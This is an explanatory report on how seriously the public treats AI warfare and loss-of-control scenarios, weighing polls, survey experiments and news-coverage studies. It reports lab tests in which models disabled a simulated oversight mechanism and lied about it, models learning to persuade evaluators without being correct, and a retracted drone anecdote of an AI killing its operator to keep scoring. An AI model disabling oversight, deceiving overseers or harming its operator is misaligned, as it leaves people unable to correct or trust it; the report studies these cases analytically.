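# AI taking over warfare or killing its creators: how seriously the public debate treats these scenarios, and how strong the evidence is

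## The feared scenarios and how to compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human perception or judgement, such as picking out a vehicle in a photograph or writing a computer program. For almost as long as computers have existed, people have worried that such machines could escape human control. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the possibility, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to prepare at the request of governments. A separate debate concerns weapons that choose their own targets, which states have discussed in Geneva since 2014, according to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The two debates tend to merge in public, and the nickname "killer robots" adds to the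 confusion because it could describe either a missile launcher or a murderous android.

### From targeting software to extinction

The scenario closest to current practice is AI-assisted targeting, in which software proposes or ranks targets and a person formally approves the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation that watches over the laws of war. A post on its blog, *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), describes decision-support software as "fully integrated" into today's armed conflicts, where armies use it to plan, find targets and assess the effects of attacks. In a submission to the United Nations (UN), the ICRC acknowledged that such tools may reduce civilian harm if they are well designed and properly used.

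Critics worry about the judgement of the person who approves the software's recommendations. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) lists several ways in which the software can wear down human judgement, including automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without checking it. Time pressure makes this worse and can turn approval into mostly a formality, even with a human still in the loop. InDepthNews' *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control* gives the example of an operator who faces hundreds of recommendations and has a few seconds to approve them.

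Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely is not autonomous in this sense. Autonomous weapons don't need AI, or even recent technology. In a working paper on how such weapons select targets, Sari (2026) gives the example of the Phalanx, a ship's gun against incoming missiles that has searched for and detected threats by itself since 1980.

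The border between assistance and autonomy is harder to draw than these examples suggest. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2025), treats the two as distinct but finds that both change the human role in targeting. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the government experts in Geneva, counts a weapon as autonomous even if a person has set the parameters of its targets beforehand. In September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of those experts clarified that a system's capabilities matter, whatever its designers intended, and that it also matters who picks the individual target. An officer who orders an attack on one particular formation has chosen the targets, while one who clears a weapon to attack any tank in an area has chosen only a category and left the weapon to select the individual tanks.

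AI that advises on command and nuclear decisions, or makes them itself, is further from present fact. The software would tell a general or a head of government that an enemy seemed about to strike, and recommend a response. A person could refuse that advice, at least in principle, but if the system had authority, its output would start the attack. Much of this fear is about speed. The ICRC is concerned that military AI could accelerate the pace and scale of warfare and make it less predictable. For example, two nuclear powers that each rely on fast software to read the other's moves might go from a skirmish to a launch before anyone has checked whether the first warning was right. Such an error could kill millions of people, while a targeting error kills those at one address, so a long record of good decisions would offer little reassurance.

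Another feared scenario involves AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools over many steps. If a website is broken, a chatbot can suggest a fix, while an agent may read the code, change it, test the change and put the repaired site online. The fear is that an agent will do something its operators forbade, and conceal it or resist correction. Researchers have produced small versions of this in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe tests in which models ordered to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when testers confronted them, made false statements about what they had done. Misbehavior after such an order is weaker evidence of the danger than unprompted misbehavior would be.

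The most extreme scenario is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities for it. They also reported that the length of task an agent could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such judgements quickly go out of date. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology grades the problem by levels, up to a fifth at which corrective measures no longer work, and considers a gradual onset more likely than a sudden one.

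In the most extreme scenario, everybody dies. Many versions of it involve superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Such a system would outdo the best physicists at physics, the best generals at strategy and the best lawyers at persuasion, whereas a chess program that beats every grandmaster can only play chess. Human extinction is the clearest case of an existential risk, a term that also covers any permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a hundred million people would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. Some find it plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would reveal the danger in time.

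The order is rough. For instance, researchers have observed small-scale defiance by AI agents, but nobody has seen an AI system start a nuclear war.

### Delegated warfare, and systems that turn on their makers

These scenarios involve two different fears. The first is delegated warfare, in which people hand fighting over to machines that do what people built them to do, but too fast or too badly. The second is that a system turns against the people who made it.

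The terms used in this debate are easy to misread. Before the treaty conference of November 2026, an official quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) spoke of the "existential dangers" of autonomous weapons. The specific harms in the same statement are unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability, which are grave but do not include extinction. "Loss of control" is also ambiguous. When the ICRC (2026) writes of a potential "loss of human control over the use of force", it means that people would no longer really decide who or what gets attacked, not that the weapons would stop obeying.

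The delegated warfare scenario requires only a weapon or targeting tool, a commander willing to rely on it, and a situation that its designers did not foresee or that moves too quickly for anyone to intervene. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of an army that uses a civilian bus to carry soldiers, which makes the bus a lawful target for that time. The bus then goes back to carrying civilians, but an autonomous weapon set to attack it strikes anyway. The weapon has not malfunctioned and has no aims of its own; it strikes because the bus still matches its target description.

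Much more has to be in place for a system to turn on its makers. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. It must tend to use them that way. And people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do.

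The usual explanation for the propensity is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. In the standard example, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin was always in the same spot during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to get the coin, but nobody could have told the difference until the coin was moved. Misalignment can also come from rewarding the wrong thing. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Neither case involves hatred or consciousness, and the fear of AI turning on people does not depend on them.

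One fear can therefore come true without the other. If engineers solved misalignment completely, so that every weapon did exactly what its commander intended, a commander could still use those weapons to carry out a massacre. If every army gave up autonomous weapons for good, an AI agent running a cloud provider's servers would still have critical systems around it, wide access and extensive permissions, and it would still be a threat if it were misaligned and capable enough. So a remedy for one fear can leave the other unchanged, and evidence about one can be of little use in judging the other. A mistaken drone strike is poor evidence that AI will rebel, and an agent that cheats in a test reveals little about whether armies can keep civilians safe.

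The fears overlap in places. An armed force that connects AI systems to weapons also gives a misaligned system more means of doing harm. The provision in the Geneva draft that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention would guard against both dangers. Bengio and colleagues also describe "passive loss of control", in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop directing events, though no system ever resisted them. An army that approves every recommendation on its screens is moving toward this. A person might also deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or conviction, and the result would look like a revolt even though the system was following instructions.

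### What counts as taking a fear seriously

A society can take a danger seriously in several ways, which do not rise and fall together. Belief is the share of people who accept a claim, such as that AI could one day wipe out humanity. Salience is how high people rank the issue among their concerns. News attention is the amount and prominence of coverage. Binding action means laws and treaties that impose legal obligations, as opposed to speeches, pledges and resolutions.

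A person can tell a pollster that AI might end the human race and then vote on the price of food without contradicting themselves. Agreeing with a statement takes little effort, and the question itself may prompt the respondent to think about the idea for the first time that year. Ranking is harder, because respondents then have to weigh AI against rent, illness and crime. News coverage depends on events, so one dramatic incident can fill front pages for a week without changing public opinion, while a slow harm may never make a headline.

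Binding action depends less on how many people want it than on who can block it. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, but the November conference, which decides by consensus, produced no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Binding action can also come without wide public concern. Presumably hardly anyone ever named blinding lasers as a leading problem, yet an international protocol has covered them for years. So a low score on one measure of seriousness is weak evidence about the others, and the claim that "people are not taking this seriously" is unclear unless it specifies a measure.

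### Four questions for any feared harm

How seriously people take a danger doesn't show how good their reasons are. Four questions help in judging those reasons, and they work as well for fraud as for extinction.

- Has it happened? This sounds like a yes-or-no question and often is not. Al-Monitor (2026) carried the statement that autonomous weapons are "already used in the battlefield", along with a warning from the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president that the world was close to letting machines target humans autonomously. Both can be true, because some of these weapons attack missiles or radars. In individual attacks, moreover, public information does not always establish how far a human was involved.
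- How well does anyone count it? A harm can be certain and still lack a decent number. Bengio and colleagues call the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images well documented, and in the same breath say that systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited.
- Which steps of the causal chain has anyone observed? For harms that have not happened, this is where most of the evidence lies. Researchers have seen fragments of the chain that leads to loss of control, such as deception in laboratory tests. As of the end of 2025 they had not seen a system combine the necessary abilities over a long period in the real world. A chain with some links in view deserves more attention than one with none, but the missing links still have to hold.
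- How bad would it be? The number of victims matters here, and so does whether anyone could recover afterwards.

Bengio and colleagues define risk in the usual way, as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Reducing the answers to a single score of this kind is useful when the probability rests on data, but the score does not show where the probability came from.

Suppose that an AI-enabled crime kills 1,000 people a year, a figure known from death records, and that an AI accident has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people alive. The accident's expected toll is then 8,000 deaths a year, eight times that of the crime. But the one-in-a-million chance is an estimate, and no data set could establish the true figure. If it is one in a hundred million, the expected toll falls to 80 deaths a year, far fewer than the crime causes. If it is one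 in ten thousand, the expected toll rises to 800,000, which is 800 times that of the crime.

The scores are easier to argue about when they are kept separate. The crime has strong evidence, clear plausibility and limited severity. The accident has no direct evidence and the greatest possible severity, so how seriously to take it depends on plausibility, meaning how likely the unobserved steps are given what people know about the observed ones. Someone who sees only the combined score may mistake the horror of the outcome for evidence that it is coming. The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of past cases as a sign of safety. That is a fair rule of thumb for most dangers, but it is worthless for human extinction because nobody would survive to record a case.

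## What surveys and survey experiments show about public belief

In August 2025, YouGov gave 1,128 American citizens a list of possible causes of human extinction and let each choose up to three. Robots and AI came fifth with 16%, far behind nuclear war with 55% (YouGov, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Two months later, YouGov asked 1,770 adults, on behalf of Yahoo News, how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered somewhat or very likely (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). Public opinion rarely shifts that much in two months, so most of the difference probably comes from the change of question.

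### The main polls

Later polls produced figures throughout this range and above it. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The Argument, the magazine where Jain directs political data, ran the poll in early summer 2026.

Several more polls followed in September, while warnings from people inside the AI companies were in the news. For Politico, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm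 people. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had the highest figure, at the end of the month, with 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the sample size as 1,202.

In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled adults about several possible consequences of AI. One-third saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares survey answers from 2023 and 2026.

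| Poll and dates | Sample (US) | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | Up to three causes "most likely to cause human extinction" | 16% chose robots or AI | YouGov |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely | SmarterArticles |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely | Jain |
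| YouGov trend, 2023 to 2026 | Adults, by ideology | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | Liberals 42% to 61%; conservatives 45% to 44% | YouGov |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Degree of risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Express Tribune |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, or that people will misuse it | Majorities worry about both, more of them about misuse | CBS News |
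| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Concern that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very and 35% somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk | The Pulse of NH |

Sample quality does not explain the spread. Quinnipiac calls random landline and mobile numbers, and Ipsos also recruits its panel at random, whereas YouGov surveys people who volunteered. The two random samples are therefore more likely to represent the country, yet they produced 73% and 33%.

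### Why the answers differ so much

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone this century. She would surely be concerned, and she might call the risk moderate given what is at stake. But she wouldn't call extinction likely, and if she could pick only three causes from a list, she might choose nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic. The same belief would put her in Quinnipiac's 73% and Politico's "moderate" group, but not in Jain's 27% or YouGov's 16%.

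Answers like hers matter a good deal in the Politico poll. In total, 63% answered "almost certain", "significant" or "moderate". Politico described them as the share who say AI "could destroy humanity one day", in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That description is fair, because anyone who sees a moderate risk must accept that it could happen, but a hurried reader might conclude that 63% of Americans expect it. Without the "moderate" answers the total is 37%, close to the 33% who saw a high risk in the ABC poll a month later.

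The two polls that asked what was likely are harder to reconcile, since Yahoo's figure is about twice Jain's. Yahoo's poll covered all adults and Jain's only registered voters, and the two were more than seven months apart. The difference in wording may matter more, because "destroy humanity" can suggest the ruin of society or of human character, whereas "go extinct" has only one meaning. This is a guess, and testing it would take a poll that gave each wording to half the respondents.

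There is better evidence on how people compare AI with other dangers. In an older survey, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of extinction. Seventy percent said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 44% said this of AI, and 25% of an alien invasion. When respondents chose from a list in August 2025, 55% chose nuclear war, 16% AI and 2% aliens.

Someone who considers one danger at a time probably takes "somewhat likely" to mean "I can imagine that", whereas a list makes them compare the dangers they can imagine. That would explain why a quarter of the country seems to expect aliens to exterminate it. The limit of three choices also lowers the figures, but it can't be the whole explanation. People who named any cause in the August poll chose about 2.3 on average, so many could have added AI but didn't.

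Timescales have a similar effect. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in all. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults that month, partly to check YouGov's findings, and asked about specific periods. An estimated 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Only about 4% considered AI the most likely of the existential threats listed.

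Naming a cause may also raise stated concern. In another survey, YouGov asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, without specifying AI, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. Everyone who worries about AI ending the human race should logically worry about a technology doing it, so this share should be at least as high as the share concerned about AI. It was slightly lower than the share for the 2023 question about AI. When the question named AI in 2026, even 44% of conservatives, the less worried group, were concerned. But these surveys took place at different times and the differences are only a few points, so the effect looks real but small.

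### Has the fear grown?

Concern about AI ending the human race may have fallen between April 2023 and late 2024. In November 2023, 43% of the 1,989 adults surveyed by YouGov (2023) were concerned, three points less than in April. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% among 1,110 adults surveyed in late 2024 with nearly the same wording. Comparing different surveys can only suggest a decline, but one possible reason is that early alarm faded as AI became more familiar.

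Since then the political left has become more worried. Liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023, at 42% and 45%. By 2026 the liberal figure had risen 19 points, while the conservative figure had hardly changed. Other polls from that autumn also found Democrats more worried than Republicans. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

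This division seems to be fairly new. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI as a cause of extinction. With samples this small, the gap could be due to chance. Democrats also had fewer choices left for AI, because 56% of them had used one of their three on climate change, against 12% of Republicans. Still, nothing in that poll suggests that Democrats feared AI more than Republicans did. The parties also look alike on milder questions. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life.

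According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of 2024 Donald Trump voters and 17% of Kamala Harris voters in the Politico poll thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. The shares answering "moderate" were also close, at 27% and 29%. The only real gap was in the "significant" answers, given by 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters. So the two groups differ mainly among people with less extreme views.

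Conservatives did not become less worried about AI between 2023 and 2026, but everyone else became more worried. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and if his statements had an effect, they may have kept conservatives' concern from rising too. Liberals may have responded to what AI systems were doing, or to the president's friendliness toward the companies that make them. The polls cannot show which of these explanations is right.

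Nearly all of these surveys come from the United States. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in September 2026 in the week of a series of warnings, found growing worry in Britain too. But that worry could just as well be about jobs or schools, so the result does not show that belief in extinction has risen there.

### Human misuse, rogue machines and weapons

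Most Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac University asked which worried them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing the harm themselves. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity. A CBS News and YouGov poll that allowed people to worry about both also found more concern about misuse.

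The 33% leaves out people who fear rogue AI agents but fear terrorists with AI slightly more, since they would be in the 52%. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the more dramatic headlines, because a respondent who says that AI threatens human survival may be imagining a dictator or a criminal using it. The ABC poll leaves the same uncertainty. Its most widely feared outcome was AI hacking secure computer systems, which 73% considered a high risk, and an AI can do that on a criminal's orders or on its own.

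The clearest question on weapons comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier poll of 1,397 adults conducted in March. Fifty-one percent opposed the military using AI to select targets, and 36% supported it. The poll followed reports that the Pentagon had used technology from the AI company Anthropic in operations in Venezuela and Iran (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, 2026).

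Opinion on AI target selection varied widely with age. Generation Z (born between 1997 and 2008) opposed it by 69% to 24%, while the oldest group (born between 1928 and 1945) supported it by 47% to 32%. Respondents as a whole were almost evenly split on surveillance for security purposes, with 45% in favour and 44% against.

"Select" could describe either AI-assisted targeting or an autonomous weapon, so the 51% can't be read as opposition to autonomous weapons in particular. Opposition might well be higher if respondents were told that no person would approve the attack, and lower if they were told that a person would.

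Some of the opposition may reflect general distrust of AI rather than a considered opinion about the laws of war. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) describes scepticism about the military using AI even to analyse intelligence, which is very different from choosing targets. Respondents who would not let AI manage their money or drive their taxi were also more likely to object to the military using it.

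Many people are also unsure. When YouGov asked in August 2025 about AI's effect on international peace and security, 36% called it negative and 14% positive, but 28% saw no real effect and 23% did not know. By comparison, 58% thought AI had harmed job security.

### Why so few believers make it a priority

Jain's poll measured both whether voters think extinction is likely and whether they consider AI a top issue. It found that 27% of voters called extinction likely and 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Of all voters, 25% called extinction likely but did not list AI.

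Out of every 1,000 voters, then, about 270 think AI will probably wipe out humanity. Of these, 250 (93%) leave AI off their list and 20 include it. Altogether, 60 voters list AI, so the other 40 do not call extinction likely. They presumably list it for other reasons, such as jobs or data centres.

By the same figures, about 7% of voters who think AI will probably kill everyone list it as a leading issue (20 out of 270), compared with about 5% of other voters (40 out of 730). The belief therefore seems to make voters hardly any more likely to treat AI as a leading issue. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true share among believers could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%, but even 11% would be remarkably low for people who hold that belief.

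An obvious explanation is that respondents could choose only two issues, so a voter who would put AI third, after prices and health care, is counted the same way as one who never thinks about it. People rate AI as important when they don't have to choose between it and other issues. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% thought it important to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

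But respondents give up nothing by expressing this kind of approval, and about as many people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to protect workers. Competition for two places also fails to explain why believers answer so much like everyone else, since both groups have to pay for groceries. If the belief mattered much to people, a fair number of believers, but hardly any non-believers, should rank AI above groceries.

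Many of the 27% may have no settled belief and may have considered the idea only because a pollster asked. That would help explain why their answers change a great deal with the wording. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, describes public knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep". In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 40% said they understood the issues around AI not very much or not at all.

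Ignorance does not explain the fear well, however. In the 2024 survey that MarketingProfs describes, 36% of all respondents were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI. Respondents rated their own knowledge, which is not a very reliable measure. But in YouGov's survey of nine causes, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. People do not seem to lose the fear as they get to know the technology. Nor is it inconsistent to fear AI and use it, since one person's decision to avoid it for everyday tasks would not make extinction less likely.

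Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, offer a different explanation. They argue that a danger stays theoretical until voters see its effects in their own lives. They cite their poll, in which voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. The Rethink Priorities figures also fit this explanation, because far more people expected extinction within fifty years than within ten. People who think the danger is decades away can reasonably worry first about more immediate problems, such as paying rent.

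This explanation also works for job loss. The 6% who listed AI could do so for any reason. In March 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, so if fear of unemployment alone were enough to make people prioritise AI, far more than 6% should have listed it. Yet only 30% of people with jobs were concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete. Whatever keeps AI low on the list applies to an ordinary economic fear as well as an outlandish one, so we need not suppose that extinction is too horrible or too much like a film for people to take in.

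Helplessness may partly explain why some voters don't make AI an election issue. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who spoke to the AP, brought up the film *Terminator*, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also said he could do nothing to control where AI was going. Distrust of both parties may add to this feeling, since 49% in the ABC poll trusted neither to handle AI. But two-thirds in the same poll said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, a complaint that people who had given up would be unlikely to make.

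Distrust of the people giving the warnings is a less helpful explanation, because it could explain why someone rejects the warnings, but the puzzle is about voters who accept them. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

The best explanation is probably that many people hold the belief loosely, and that even those who hold it firmly tend to place the danger in the future. Both could change. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular but did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court had done it. Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis would make AI a leading issue. The poll's fieldwork ended in early June 2026, so the 6% cannot reflect the warnings of that September.

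### What warnings do to opinion

Some critics think that talk of extinction is harmful because it distracts the public from damage that AI is already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total and preregistered them, recording their plans before collecting the data so that they could not quietly change the hypothesis afterwards.

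Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and showed others headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which people have a fixed supply of worry, so worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another. But the headline experiments measure what people say soon after reading. They do not test whether attention to extinction takes up limited newspaper space or parliamentary time that could go to other dangers. An editor who runs a story about extinction in place of one about biased hiring software has displaced the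 second story, even if readers care just as much about biased hiring as before.

The October ABC poll is at least consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's result. It came a month after extinction warnings had filled the news, and Americans still rated more ordinary dangers higher. Besides the 73% who saw a high risk of hacking, 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, 62% thought people might lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% expected greater economic inequality, with extinction last at 33%.

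Frightening people does not necessarily get them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on how to mobilise the public about AI, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The two results are compatible, because a headline about extinction can make readers more worried about extinction and still be worse at getting them to act than a message about their job or their child's school. That would also fit the gap in Jain's poll. But a reaction to a message in a survey is only a rough guide to whether someone will later write to a politician or change their vote.

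A before-and-after survey at a Harvard event in March 2026 is much weaker evidence. Attendees chose to come, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people, and there was no control group to show how answers might have shifted without the event. People who have just heard a talk may also give the answer they think the organisers want.

Quinnipiac's polling provides a cruder, national test, because it asked Americans the same question in March 2026 and again at the end of September, after weeks of headlines warning of human extinction. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives was 55% in March and 53% in September.

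## How the news covers these scenarios

Extinction warnings filled the news in September 2026, but they had been a minor theme in earlier coverage of AI's dangers. When researchers counted which dangers news sites wrote about between 2022 and 2024, extinction came far behind job losses, political deception and privacy.

### What researchers have counted

The broadest count, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers started with the web addresses of 1.2 million articles that mentioned AI, kept those from national news outlets with a rating for political bias, and were able to download 42,853. GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, identified 16,312 articles that described harmful effects and summarised each effect. Two of the researchers sorted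 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of the articles, making them the fifth most common type of risk. Societal risks, such as unemployment and election misinformation, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Cognitive risks, such as relying too much on machines, appeared in 14.2%, and content safety risks, which include AI-generated child abuse material, in 8.3%. Environmental risks appeared in 1.9%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one article could mention several risks.

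The existential category is fairly broad, covering extinction, misalignment, and wars started by AI systems that nobody controls. Even so, it contains only about 1,180 articles (7.2% of 16,312), less than 3% of all the AI articles the researchers downloaded.

Existential risk's rank of fifth out of six is less exact than it sounds. The researchers started with twelve categories and dropped six because GPT-4o sorted those too unreliably. In the hand-checked sample, GPT-4o put about 15% of the summaries in a plainly wrong category. Errors on that scale could easily have put existential risk fifth instead of fourth, but they can't explain why societal risks appeared seven times as often. Three-quarters of the articles selected for download were missing or behind paywalls, which is a bigger problem because newspapers that charge their readers may cover AI differently. None of the six categories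 is devoted to military AI, so the count doesn't show how much coverage autonomous weapons received.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used much the same method to compare 12,385 articles from the same period, published in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. This time GPT-4o sorted the harms into seven categories devised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its labels matched the human coders' labels much more often.

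Coverage varied considerably by country. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Australian outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI (38.6%) and American outlets least (31.1%). Extinction falls under safety, failures and limitations in this scheme, a category that also includes chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. That category appeared in about a fifth of American and Israeli articles, the highest shares.

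Within that category, American outlets on the left tended to cover AI that works badly, while those on the right concentrated on AI that could cause mass harm or extinction. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this contrast but do not measure how common it is, and outlets on the right supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles. The 27-country figures show a similar difference, with existential risks in 9.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% from left-wing ones. But both studies draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were independent. If the difference is real, it didn't carry over to readers for long, because by 2026 American liberals were more afraid of extinction than conservatives were.

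In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) examined whose views on AI get into newspapers. They chose a quality paper and a tabloid each from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The articles run from November 2020 to 17 November 2022, 13 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Eleven trained coders read 2,594 articles, found some interpretation of AI in 1,588 of them, and noted who had offered it.

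Journalists supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. Campaign groups, ordinary citizens, and the military and courts hardly appeared. Excluding journalists, business people supplied more than a third of the interpretations. Zai and colleagues also used software to identify who was interpreting AI, and in those results politicians were the largest group, at 32.8%. But the software counted anyone who was the subject of a sentence, including people who had said nothing about AI, so the human coders' figures are more reliable.

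Most of the interpretations the coders found in this coverage, which predates ChatGPT, were favourable. The most common theme was progress, at 35.5%, and the least common was ethics. The study groups euphoric and apocalyptic views of AI in one category, in which business people and politicians were the most euphoric. Campaigners, citizens and experts from outside science, who had no stake in the business, leaned toward apocalyptic views.

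Earlier research that Zai and colleagues review suggests that AI was hardly a news topic until the early 2010s, and that coverage then rose steeply and a growing share of it was negative. The research also suggests that ethical questions came up more often in articles about AI and the military than in other articles about AI.

### The drone that killed nobody

Counts like these include false articles as well as true ones. In 2023, for example, news outlets reported a story about a military drone as a real event, though it never happened.

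In May of that year Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator giving the final permission to fire. The drone earned points for destroying sites, and when the operator's refusals kept it from earning them, it killed the operator. After its trainers began deducting points for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders.

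Hamilton described this as something the Air Force had done, and the society printed his account in a summary of the conference. News sites around the world picked it up in early June. Vice reported in its headline that the drone had gone rogue and killed its operator in a simulated test.

An Air Force spokeswoman then denied that any such simulation had taken place. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to, because the outcome was plausible.

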